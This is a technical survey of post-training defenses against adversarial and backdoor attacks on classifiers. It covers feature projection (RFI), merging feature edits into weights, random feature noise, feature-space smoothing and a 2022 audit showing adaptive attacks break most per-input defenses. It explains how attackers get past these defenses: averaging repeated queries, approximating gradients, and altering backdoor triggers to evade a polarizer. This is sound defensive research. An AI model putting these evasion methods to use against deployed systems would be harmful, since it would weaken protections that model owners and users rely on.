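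A polarizer could be vulnerable to the same attack. The original weights still contain the backdoor, so an altered trigger that gets past the new layer could activate it. However, NPD and CNPD train on deliberately altered images, as does SAU, which was among the more resistant methods.

CNPD may have another weakness because it relies on the original network's first prediction. Its training and its bound cover changes that push both the original and defended networks toward the same class. An attacker could instead look for an image that the original network classifies as "cat" and the defended one as "dog". CNPD would then filter out false evidence for "cat", even though the attacker's target is "dog".

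The network's structure could give an attacker another way around the layer. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so some features bypass a layer inserted inside a block. An attacker who controls training and expects a polarizer could try to make the backdoor depend on those features.

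## Projecting features onto a fixed subspace

The neural polarizer needs about a thousand training updates to find its matrix. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) introduces RFI, a defense against adversarial examples that instead calculates its matrix directly from the features of the training images. RFI uses this matrix to project each feature vector onto a fixed subspace, keeping the part that lies along certain directions and discarding the rest.

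### Choosing the directions to keep

RFI works on the last hidden layer, where only a linear output layer separates the features from the class scores. In a ResNet-18 this layer has 512 features. If φ(x) is the feature vector for image x, the score for class c is β_c · φ(x), where β_c is that class's list of 512 weights. The steps are:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute the matrix Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. Singh and colleagues call it a covariance, although they don't subtract the mean first.
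2. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are 512 perpendicular directions u of length 1. The eigenvalue λ of each one is the average squared size of the features along it.
3. Score every direction for every class with s = λ(β_c · u)². The score is high if the features are large along that direction and the class depends on it.
4. Keep the K highest-scoring directions for each class, and pool them as the columns of a matrix U.
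5. Replace each feature vector φ(x) with its projection, UUᵀφ(x).

The only parameter the defender chooses is K, which Singh and colleagues set to the number of classes because the eigenvalues of their CIFAR-10 models drop sharply after the tenth. With ten classes and K at 10, the pool holds between 10 and 100 directions, depending on how much the sets chosen for different classes overlap. The method needs many representative images but no labels. For a dataset with 200 classes, the researchers used 100 training images per class.

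### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has two features and its cat score is twice the first feature. The dog score is the negative of the cat score, so the classifier predicts "cat" when the cat score is positive. The training set has two cats, with features (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two dogs, with features (−3, −1) and (−1, −3).

For these four images, Σ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 3 in the other two. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 8, and along (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 2. The cat weights are (2, 0), so (β · u)² is 2 for both directions, and the scores are 16 and 4. With K at 1, the defender keeps only the (1, 1) direction, and the projection replaces both features with their average.

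| Image | Features | Cat score | Projected features | Cat score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (3, 1) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Second cat | (1, 3) | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Second cat, attacked | (−1, 4) | −2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| Unusual cat | (2, −3) | 4 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 |

Before the edit, an attacker could change the second cat's label by moving its features a distance of slightly over 1. Afterward, the shortest move that works is about 2.8. An attacker who knows about the projection can make that move by subtracting slightly more than 2 from both features. But the edit also makes the network misclassify the unusual cat, whose score depended on the discarded direction.

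### What the robustness bound assumes

Singh and colleagues justify the scoring rule with a lower bound on robustness. They define robustness for a class as the average, over images, of the correct target value times the model's score after the worst change of length Δ or less. If M is the matrix that edits the features, then

robustness ≥ β_cᵀΣMβ_c − LΔ‖M‖‖β_c‖√(σ² + β_cᵀΣβ_c).

Here ‖M‖ is the most that M can stretch a vector, and ‖β_c‖ is the length of the class's weight vector. The bound assumes that:

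- the correct targets are numbers equal to the original model's scores plus independent random noise, with an average of zero and a variance of at most σ²
- changing the image by a distance d moves the features by at most L × d.

Under the first assumption, classification is a regression problem that the model already solves correctly on average. The second assumption holds for many networks, but L may be so large that the bound is uninformative because it is negative.

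For any projection, ‖M‖ is 1, so the subtracted term is the same whichever directions the defender keeps. The choice affects only the first term, which equals the sum of the kept directions' scores s when those directions are eigenvectors of Σ. For a given K, the defender therefore gets the best bound by keeping the highest-scoring directions. But no score is negative, so the bound is highest when the defender keeps every direction. So the bound helps rank the directions but gives no reason to discard any, and the evidence for discarding them comes from the experiments.

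The method takes little computation because it searches only among existing eigenvectors. Searching every possible K-dimensional subspace could in theory find more robust ones, but Singh and colleagues' procedure for this needs another eigenvector calculation for each class, or 11 in total for CIFAR-10 and 1,001 for ImageNet. The restricted search needs one eigenvector calculation, followed by 5,120 scores for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. Queries would take equally long with either search.

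### Small gains on robust models

Singh and colleagues tested RFI on CIFAR-10 with several versions of ResNet-18, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. The attack took 40 gradient steps against the defended model itself, with the usual limit on changes to each color value. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, RFI | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, RFI |
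|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28 | 88.53 | 1.02 | 4.35 |
| PGD | 83.53 | 83.22 | 42.20 | 43.29 |
| IAT | 91.86 | 91.26 | 44.76 | 46.95 |
| C&W | 85.16 | 84.91 | 40.12 | 42.33 |
| TRADES | 81.22 | 80.68 | 51.93 | 53.50 |

RFI raised the TRADES model's robust accuracy by 1.57 points and reduced its clean accuracy by 0.54 points. The ordinary model gained 3.33 points of robust accuracy but lost 6.75 points of clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. RFI is therefore a small addition to adversarial training and can't replace it.

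The ordinary model's drop in performance also weakens one argument for setting K to the number of classes. Singh and colleagues point out that late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, which would leave about as many useful directions as classes. If this fully described the ordinary model's features, discarding the other directions should have reduced its performance very little.

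Some of the robust accuracies are too high because the attack didn't find the best adversarial examples. Attacking the original C&W model directly left its accuracy at 40.0%, but examples made to fool the RFI version cut it to 3.9%. The same test cut the PGD model's accuracy from 42.2% to 34.8%. The TRADES model's accuracy fell only from 52.0% to 51.7%, so its results are the most trustworthy.

RFI's larger measured gain on models with a fitted output temperature almost certainly came from a weaker attack, because a temperature can't change any predicted label. With a fitted temperature, RFI raised the TRADES model's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 58.2%, but adversarial examples made on the original model lowered the RFI version's accuracy to 52.9%, below the accuracy without RFI.

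AutoAttack is a stricter test that combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore never be higher than under any one of the four, but in some of the published results it is. The last two columns below correct for this by taking the lowest accuracy reported under any of the attacks. The models were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and K is 10.

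| Model | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, RFI | Lowest result, original | Lowest result, RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabeled images | 59.53 | 60.72 | 59.53 | 60.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.25 | 50.75 | 49.25 | 50.75 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.42 | 54.64 | 50.12 | 51.19 |
| WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 67.31 | 67.29 | 67.31 | 67.29 |

Three models gained 0.7 to 1.5 points, while the strongest gained nothing. On CIFAR-100, four models had reported AutoAttack gains of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

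RFI adds essentially no inference time. On a PreActResNet-18, the average time per image was 0.2760 milliseconds without RFI and 0.2777 with it. SODEF and Anti-adv, two defenses that compute a correction for each input, took 0.5133 and 1.5127 milliseconds. On one larger network, inference was slightly faster with RFI than with no defense, so differences this small are probably measurement noise.

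The edit adds little overhead, but its position matters. Projecting the features one layer earlier cut the PGD model's robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%. The method fails there possibly because the earlier layer has no class weights of its own for scoring the directions.

### Folding an edit into the weights

In the two-feature example, the defender can get the same results without touching the features. Changing the cat weights from (2, 0) to (1, 1) gives the four images scores of 4, 4, 3 and −1, exactly as the projection did. In general, if P is the projection UUᵀ, then

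β_c · (Pφ(x)) = (Pβ_c) · φ(x).

Singh and colleagues run RFI this way. They project the output weights once and then use the network normally, which explains the timing results.

The same algebra works for other edits. Suppose the defender changes the features h to Mh + c, where M is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector, and the next layer computes Wh + b. The result is

W(Mh + c) + b = (WM)h + (Wc + b).

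The defender can therefore replace the weights W with WM and the bias b with Wc + b, and remove the edit. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) also gives the formula for merging an edit into the layer before it. If that layer computes h = Vz + d, its new weights are MV and its new bias is Md + c. Either way, the result is an ordinary model file that needs no special code.

Merging at no running cost requires three things:

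- The edit is linear, constant or a sum of the two, which makes it affine.
- M and c are the same for every input and every position.
- A linear layer comes directly before or after the edit, with no non-linear step between them.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Let e be the edit. If new weights W′ and a new bias b′ give the same output for every h, then We(h) + b = W′h + b′, so the part of the edit that the next layer uses must be affine.

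An affine edit can still change different inputs by different amounts. Zhu and Khalili fit a quadratic function to a language model's features h that estimates how strongly they express a concept, such as truthfulness. Its gradient is 2Ah + w, where A is a fixed matrix and w is a fixed vector, so the gradient depends on h. Adding α times the gradient changes h to (I + 2αA)h + αw, which is affine and can be merged. They prove that quadratic functions are the most complex smooth functions for which the edit is affine.

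In a test on Llama-2-7B with questions that invite common misconceptions, a judging model rated 41.6% of answers true when the edit varied with the features and 38.6% when every input received the average edit. Both versions applied the same change on average, so the difference came from adapting the edit to the input.

### Which edits pass the test

The table applies the three conditions to the main kinds of feature edit. A language-model edit that adds fixed amounts to a set of sparse features counts as adding a constant vector, since the combined change is one vector.

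| Feature edit | Can it be merged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | Yes | It is one matrix. |
| Fixed pruning mask | Yes | It multiplies each feature by a constant. |
| Inserted linear layer | Yes, with care at image borders | It is a matrix plus a constant. |
| Constant vector at every position | Yes | It only changes a bias. |
| Cap | No | It is non-linear. |
| Random noise | No | It changes with every draw. |
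| Input-dependent mask | No | M changes with the input. |
| Edit at selected positions | No | All positions share the same weights. |

An affine edit must map the average of two inputs to the average of their edited values, which gives a quick test for whether an edit is affine. A cap at 2 fails this test because it maps the inputs 1 and 3 to 1 and 2, which average 1.5, but leaves the average input, 2, unchanged.

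An input-dependent mask may be linear for any one image, but merging it into the network would require different weights for each mask. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) uses such a mask, keeping neurons according to their importance to particular classes. Edits limited to certain positions can't be merged for a similar reason. CounterSteer changes only tokens that came from tools, while a merged edit would also change the user's own words. A defender can merge the average value of random noise into a bias, but repeating a query then always gives the same answer.

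The original neural polarizer passes the test, but its merged version can differ at the edges of the image. A 3×3 convolution usually surrounds its input with a ring of zeros. The inserted layer adds its constant only inside that ring, while the merged bias is computed as if the constant were present at all nine filter positions. At a corner, five of those nine positions are in the ring. The mismatch matters in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 because the last stage is only 4×4, so 12 of its 16 positions touch an edge. *Diverse Branch Block* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixes it by filling the ring with the inserted layer's constant instead of zeros. A defender would have to do this while training the polarizer. The class-conditional version can't be merged even with this padding, because its filter depends on the network's first prediction.

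Skip connections also make it harder to reproduce a feature edit by changing weights. Most language models, like ResNets, add a block's input x to its output F(x), and the skipped path has no weights to change. Suppose an edit halves the sum. The result is 2.5 if x is 3 and F(x) is 2, or if x is 1 and F(x) is 4. To match it by rescaling only F(x), the defender would have to multiply F(x) by −0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, so no single factor works for both. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that weight edits inside such a block and feature edits after it can produce different functions. Adding a constant vector to the sum is an exception, because the vector can be added to the block's last bias instead.

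*MeanSparse*, from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), fails the test but is simple and adds almost no computation. Its fixed rule replaces a feature with its channel's average if the feature is within α standard deviations of that average, and otherwise leaves it alone. Only α is tuned. The rule removes small variations, which an attacker can exploit. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a leading CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

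That gain is about as large as RFI's best CIFAR-10 result, and the starting model was much stronger. However, the rule's gradient is zero near the average, which can make gradient attacks less effective without making the model more robust. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces but doesn't remove this concern.

### What still separates feature edits from weight edits

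An affine feature edit next to a linear layer can also be described as a weight edit. At the last layer, the reverse is usually true too. If no class's weights are a linear combination of the others', as is typical with 512 features and ten classes, then for any new weights W′ there is a matrix M such that WM = W′. Fine-tuning only the output layer's weights is therefore equivalent to some linear edit of the features. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, removing the third feature's weight from the dog score had the same effect as multiplying that feature by zero, but no weight edit was equivalent to capping it.

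One remaining difference is how the defender finds the edit. RFI changes up to 5,120 output weights in a ten-class ResNet-18, but Σ, the original weights and K determine them. Fine-tuning the same layer would search over all 5,120 values. A constant steering vector also has few values to set. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a bias change, which has 4,096 values in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, compared with about 17 million in the layer's full matrix.

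Several methods use features to find an edit and then apply it to the weights. *SALVE* (2025) identifies interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks feature vectors into parts. It then uses those features to rescale an image classifier's last-layer weights. *SWEET* (2026) addresses language models' reliance on misleading cues. It finds a unit direction d in the features and changes the weights of selected components from W to (I − ddᵀ)W, so their outputs have no part along d. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into a weight edit whose effect grows as the input features align more closely with a second direction.

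A merged edit is also limited to an affine response to the input, so a large enough feature along a direction it keeps can still defeat it, as in the cat-and-dog example. An edit that runs with each query can instead cap that feature, act only on suspicious tokens or change at random.

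## Adding random noise to hidden features

A query-based attacker learns from how a model's scores change between queries. If the defender adds fresh random noise to the features on every query, some of that change comes from the noise, and the attacker can't tell how much. Nguyen and colleagues call this the randomized feature defense. It needs no training and only one pass through the network. The noise can change labels as well as scores, so it can also hinder attackers who see only labels, unlike AAA and other output edits that preserve labels.

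An older defense adds noise to the image rather than to the hidden features. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyzed this defense, which is the natural comparison for feature noise.

### Estimating a direction from two scores

Unlike a white-box attacker, a query-based attacker has to estimate the gradient. Let L(x) be the margin of image x. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a small distance η along it and computes

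(L(x + ηu) − L(x)) / η × u.

NES approximates the gradient by averaging many random directions, each weighted by the change in loss along it. Random-search attacks such as Square use only the sign of that change to decide whether to keep a step.

Both kinds of attack depend on a small difference between two scores. In an invented example, an image has a margin of 2.00 and a good step would lower it to 1.97. If the noise gives each reported margin a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two reports has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The reported margin then rises 34% of the time, causing the attacker to reject the good step. A bad step that raises the true margin by 0.03 appears to lower it equally often.

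### How much noise the attacker faces

In the notation used earlier, the feature edit is e(h(x)) = h(x) + δ. For every query, the defended model:

1. Computes the features at a chosen layer.
2. Draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve with mean zero and variance ν.
3. Adds these numbers to the features and passes the result to the next layer.
4. Does the same at any other chosen layer, then returns the scores.

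The defender chooses the layers and the noise level. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the attacker's chance of making the wrong choice rises with

R = (2ν / μ) × (‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖²).

Here μ is the variance of the attacker's own random step, ‖∇ₕL‖ measures how strongly the margin responds to the features at the chosen layer, and ‖∇ₓL‖ measures how strongly it responds to the image. The 2 comes from the attacker comparing two queries, each with its own noise. If the margin changes linearly over such small distances, the chance of a wrong choice is exactly arctan(√R)/π. The table shows this calculation for some invented values.

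| Defense noise ÷ attack noise (ν/μ) | Ratio of squared gradients | R | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 42% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 | 6% |

The chance never exceeds 50%, because pure noise can at most reduce the attacker's odds to a coin flip. Past a certain point, more noise therefore lowers accuracy and adds little protection.

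In the last row, the attacker takes much larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost always succeeded when the attacker's noise was as large as the defender's. But larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate. In their ImageNet tests, raising NES's step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ratio of gradients in VGG19 was higher after they moved images one step toward an adversarial example. The noise should therefore mislead the attacker more often as the attack progresses.

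### Why a hidden layer might work better than the input

With input noise, the ratio of gradients is always 1. A hidden layer with a higher ratio isn't automatically better, because noise that disturbs the margin enough to mislead an attacker can also change the label of an ordinary image. For any single image, both effects depend on the same quantity, ν‖∇ₕL‖².

The advantage of hidden noise over input noise comes from differences between images. Suppose two clean images have margins of 1 and 10, and input noise disturbs both margins with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise at a hidden layer might disturb the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. With either kind of noise, the model mislabels the first image about 2% of the time and the second almost never. But an attacker targeting the second image faces six times as much disturbance with hidden noise. A good layer for adding noise is one where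 the noise strongly disturbs the margins of images whose clean margins are large.

Nguyen and colleagues compared layers of VGG19 at noise levels that would each lower accuracy by about 1%. Noise in the first few layers protected the model about as well as noise at the input, and noise in deeper layers protected it better. The researchers also added the same amount of noise to one layer at a time and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 queries. SignHunt is an attack that estimates only the sign of the gradient.

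| Model and layer | Gradient size at that layer | Robust accuracy, Square | Robust accuracy, SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 1 | 1.32 | 56.7% | 21.5% |
| VGG19, layer 4 | 0.84 | 52.5% | 18.7% |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 2.51 | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| VGG19, layer 15 | 1.71 | 50.6% | 37.4% |
| ViT, layer 1 | 0.62 | 77.3% | 26.1% |
| ViT, layer 4 | 0.46 | 75.3% | 28.0% |
| ViT, layer 8 | 0.32 | 65.8% | 26.9% |
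| ViT, layer 11 | 0.21 | 48.3% | 23.1% |

Layers with larger gradients mostly have higher robust accuracy, as the theorem predicts, but layer 15 of VGG19 has the second-largest gradient and the lowest accuracy against Square. The best depth also differs between the two networks. In ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the first layer gave the best protection against Square. The test held the noise fixed across layers, but not the loss of clean accuracy, so a defender can't use it to determine which layer offers the best trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

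### Feature noise and input noise at the same cost

For a fairer comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tuned input noise and feature noise to lose about the same amount of clean accuracy. The table gives their ImageNet results with the stronger of two noise settings, chosen to lose about 2%. Each cell lists the percentages for no defense, input noise and feature noise, in that order. The attackers had 10,000 queries per image. DeiT is another transformer.

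| Model | Clean accuracy | Square | NES | SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2 / 71.4 / 71.2 | 0 / 17.8 / 22.2 | 0 / 11.5 / 28.4 | 0 / 27.1 / 32.8 |
| ResNet50 | 80.4 / 78.5 / 78.4 | 0.2 / 39.8 / 41.5 | 4.3 / 41.5 / 40.6 | 0.4 / 47.2 / 49.3 |
| DeiT | 82.0 / 79.6 / 79.8 | 0 / 66.0 / 69.0 | 0.8 / 67.1 / 65.3 | 0 / 64.3 / 64.3 |
| ViT | 79.2 / 77.1 / 77.2 | 0 / 60.9 / 62.9 | 7.3 / 59.2 / 58.1 | 0 / 52.7 / 55.3 |

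Both kinds of noise are far better than no noise. Feature noise clearly beats input noise only on VGG19. On the other three models, the gaps are at most 3 points, which is small for a sample of 1,000 images, and input noise does slightly better against NES. With the weaker noise setting, input noise beat feature noise on ResNet50 against all three attacks (39.5% to 36.0% against Square), but it reduced clean accuracy by about half a point more.

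Input noise was also better against SignFlip, the label-only attack. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 kept 86.0% robust accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, at nearly identical clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, which uses the same quantity, ν‖∇ₕL‖², to analyze label-only attacks. Measurements on the same network suggested that noise would work better in deeper layers.

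An outside test by Dashtbani and colleagues also had mixed results. The table shows attack success after up to 10,000 queries. For input noise, it uses the noise level whose accuracy loss was closest to that of feature noise. Bandit is a gradient-estimating attack that reuses information from earlier steps. The ResNet-50 results are for ImageNet and the rest are for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Noise | Accuracy lost | Square succeeds | Bandit succeeds |
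|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Input | 0.8 points | 89.8% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Feature | 0.6 points | 70.9% | 57.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Input | 1.1 points | 81.6% | 49.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Feature | 0.7 points | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | Input | 0.5 points | 55.1% | 32.4% |
| VGG-16 | Feature | 3.0 points | 54.4% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Input | 0.9 points | 85.9% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Feature | 0.2 points | 77.5% | 67.5% |

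Feature noise did better against Square on all four models, but input noise did better against Bandit on three. Feature noise had a large advantage on VGG19 but not on VGG-16, where it reduced accuracy six times as much as input noise did for almost the same protection against Square. Tuning may be part of the reason, because Dashtbani and colleagues chose the feature-noise level that gave the best protection against most of the attacks, not one that met a fixed accuracy loss. Their choices ranged from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for ResNet-50. The defender has only one noise level to set, but has to search for it again on each model.

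Feature noise had one advantage over randomly scaling the logits. On ResNet-18, it left the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 2.7 percentage points, the same as without a defense.

### Averaging the noise away

The theorem assumes that the noise leaves the model's average output unchanged, so an attacker can average the outputs of repeated queries, as with random logit scaling. Averaging M repeats divides both the variance of the noise and R by M. In the invented example where R is 4, ten repeats cut the share of wrong choices from 35% to 18%, but the attacker can test only a tenth as many steps with the same number of queries.

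Averaging over repeated queries often helps the attacker enough to justify the extra queries. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues gave the Square attack 10,000 queries against VGG19. Without averaging, the model kept 58.4% robust accuracy with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. With ten repeats per image, those figures fell to 23.1% and 3.2%. On ResNet50, the gap between the two defenses was smaller, with 21.1% for feature noise and 13.3% for input noise. Averaging helped the NES attack much less, leaving VGG19 with 86.0% for feature noise and 78.8% for input noise.

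When Dashtbani and colleagues kept Square at 1,000 steps and raised the number of repeats from one to ten, its success rate against a ResNet-18 rose from 56.8% to 82.7% with the weaker of two levels of input noise, and from 58.9% to 71.6% with feature noise. For strong attacks, these results don't support the 2021 conclusion by Qin and colleagues that averaging has a limited effect on input noise.

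Switching the search direction, which worked against AAA, doesn't help the attacker here because random noise has no regular pattern to exploit. When Fu and colleagues tried it against the weaker input noise, RegNet-Y's robust accuracy rose from 49.8% to 57.6%. They did not test averaging or feature noise.

Averaging repeated queries removes random errors but not a consistent bias. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use this to argue for changing the scores deterministically in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For each query, their defense uses the model's gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a misleading direction. For small steps, the attacker's chance of a wrong choice is at least roughly the angle between the true and apparent gradients, divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28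 degrees, so this lower bound is about 15%. Strong noise causes more errors than that, but repeating the query doesn't reduce the errors caused by the deterministic defense.

In a test on an ImageNet transformer, the Square attack with ten repeats succeeded 24.0% of the time against this defense and 36.2% of the time against random logit scaling. An attack that switches direction did better, at 30.1%. The method adds about 15% to inference time, and because it preserves labels, it can't stop label-only attacks. Javeri and colleagues report no results for feature noise.

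### Adding noise to an adversarially trained model

Noise works much better on a network that already resists small changes to the image. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 queries per image.

| Defense | Square | NES | SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 32.5% | 67.6% | 31.7% |
| Feature noise | 37.6% | 44.1% | 41.7% |
| Both | 77.8% | 80.6% | 67.0% |

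A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the margin change less with each of the attacker's steps, so the same noise hides those changes better. Qin and colleagues also found that input noise raised an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy against the Square attack by up to 23.1 points while maintaining clean accuracy.

Adversarial training has to come before a post-training defense or replace it, so it doesn't help a defender who can't retrain the model. Qin and colleagues propose briefly fine-tuning the model on noisy images, which takes less compute. The model then tolerates more noise at the same clean accuracy, but the defense now also changes the model's weights.

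### Averaging features to obtain a guarantee

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the defender average over the noise, so the protection doesn't depend on confusing an attacker. The method adds random noise to several copies of the image, runs each copy through the encoder (the part of the model that turns an image into features), scales each feature vector to length 1 and passes on the average. This replaces h(x), the scaled feature vector for image x, with the average of h(x + noise).

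The method certifies that an attack can't turn the features too far from their original direction. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let S be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the similarity between the averaged features of the attacked image and the clean features is at least

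2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The bound applies when Φ⁻¹(S) > ε/σ. For example, with invented values of 0.95 for S and 0.5 for σ, a change of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48.

Xia and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each image through the encoder to estimate S, but they average only eight in ordinary use. Only the image encoder has to run repeatedly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images, one copy took 0.53 seconds per image, eight took 0.89, and 64 took 4.04. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, so a system that averages eight copies approximates the one with the guarantee.

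Smoothing an ordinary encoder gives a weak guarantee, because its features change too much when the image is noisy. Xia and colleagues therefore train two extra modules, one that removes noise from the image and one that corrects the features, without changing the encoder's weights. For CLIP, a widely used image encoder, this raised the share of images with a certified similarity above 0.5 from 2.6% to 94.3% for changes of length 0.25, and from 0% to 37.2% for changes of length 0.5.

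A certificate covers every possible change within the limit, including changes from attacks not yet invented, while an empirical result covers only the attacks that someone ran. For changes of length 0.5, all the CLIP images stayed above the similarity threshold under two white-box attacks, although the certificate covered only 37.2% of them. At length 8, far beyond what the certificate covers, 79.8% of images stayed above the threshold under a standard gradient attack, but only 5.4% did under a version that adjusts its step size. Testing with only the standard attack would have badly overestimated the protection.

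The certified changes are also very small. In a 224-by-224 color image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of length about 12. Certifying the label is easier than certifying the features, since the features can move a long way without changing the label. On 50 ImageNet classes, the certified accuracy with CLIP was 72.6% at length 0.5 and 50.0% at length 1. Standard randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the labels of noisy copies, reached 73.3% and 53.0%. The guarantee was much weaker for matching photographs to captions, because many captions have similar features. With the same noise level, the correct caption was guaranteed to stay ranked first for only 3.6% of images at length 0.5.

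Smoothing also helped against larger attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. One attack changed each color value by up to 16 steps out of 255 and cut LLaVA's accuracy on a ten-class test from 92.4% to 3.8%. Smoothing with both extra modules raised accuracy under attack to 87.2% and left accuracy on clean images unchanged. When the attacker could change each value by 32 steps, accuracy fell to 35.2%. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the extra modules but used the attacks' original settings, so an attack tuned to the smoothing might do more damage.

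## Correcting the features separately for each input

A defender can use an image's own features to estimate what an attack changed, and then try to undo those changes. Unlike random noise, this correction depends on what the attacker did to the image. It usually takes extra passes through the network.

### Closed-loop control

The disturbance from an adversarial image tends to grow as it moves through a network, so closed-loop control, a method from 2021, corrects the features at every layer. The defender first runs clean images through the network and learns to compress each layer's features, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which clean features vary most. Compressing and rebuilding should change a clean image's features very little and an attacked image's features more.

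For each query, the defense adds an offset to the output of every layer. It chooses all the offsets together to minimize

sum over layers of ‖aᵢ − Rᵢ(aᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is the corrected feature vector at layer i, and Rᵢ(aᵢ) is the same vector after compression and rebuilding. Suppose a layer has two features that are always equal on clean images. If an attacked image has features (5, 1), rebuilding gives (3, 3), and the offset that removes the error with the smallest change is (−2, 2).

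With PCA at a single layer, adding the best offset is the same as projecting the features, which a defender could do with a fixed matrix, as in RFI. Closed-loop control needs a search because an offset at one layer changes the features at all later layers. It searches by gradient descent, alternating forward passes that measure the error with backward passes that determine how to change the offsets. In the version that Croce and colleagues rebuilt, each prediction took five forward passes and four backward passes.

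### The 2022 audit

Croce and colleagues tested nine per-input defenses, all published with promising results on CIFAR-10. Two of them, closed-loop control and SODEF, change the features, and the other seven change the image before it enters the network. The last three columns of the table give robust accuracy in percent as originally reported, as Croce and colleagues measured it, and for the same network without the defense. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or up to 2 for closed-loop control.

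| Defense | What it changes | Time per query | Reported | Found | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Features | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | Features | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | Image | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Anti-adv | Image | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-Purifier | Image | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Hedge Defense | Image | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
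| ADP | Image | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Contrastive reversal | Image | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| SOAP | Image | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Five of the defenses started from a network that was already robust. Four made it less robust, and the fifth, Anti-adv, made no difference. The other four defenses started from networks with almost no robustness and raised it to between 3.7% and 33.7%, well below what adversarial training achieves without slowing down queries. Croce and colleagues concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on static defenses, which run the same network on every input.

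The original paper on closed-loop control reported 50% robust accuracy, but only 11% at the usual limit of 8 steps. No trained models had been published, so Croce and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 and searched for settings that roughly matched the original results. Their version had 89.1% clean accuracy and 34.5% robust accuracy against adversarial examples made on the undefended network. The table lists the 34.5% as "reported".

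That attack ignored the defense. The developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the offsets to zero and the gradients of the search were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues approximated the gradients by letting the defense find its offsets, treating those offsets as constants, and differentiating through only the final forward pass. With these gradients, the same 20-step attack cut robust accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger attack, APGD, cut it to 5.6%. The attacker did not have to bring the offsets to zero, because the network could still give a wrong answer with the offsets in place.

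SODEF inserts a trained block between the feature extractor and the final layers. The block treats the features as a moving point z that starts at h(x) and follows

dz/dt = F(z)

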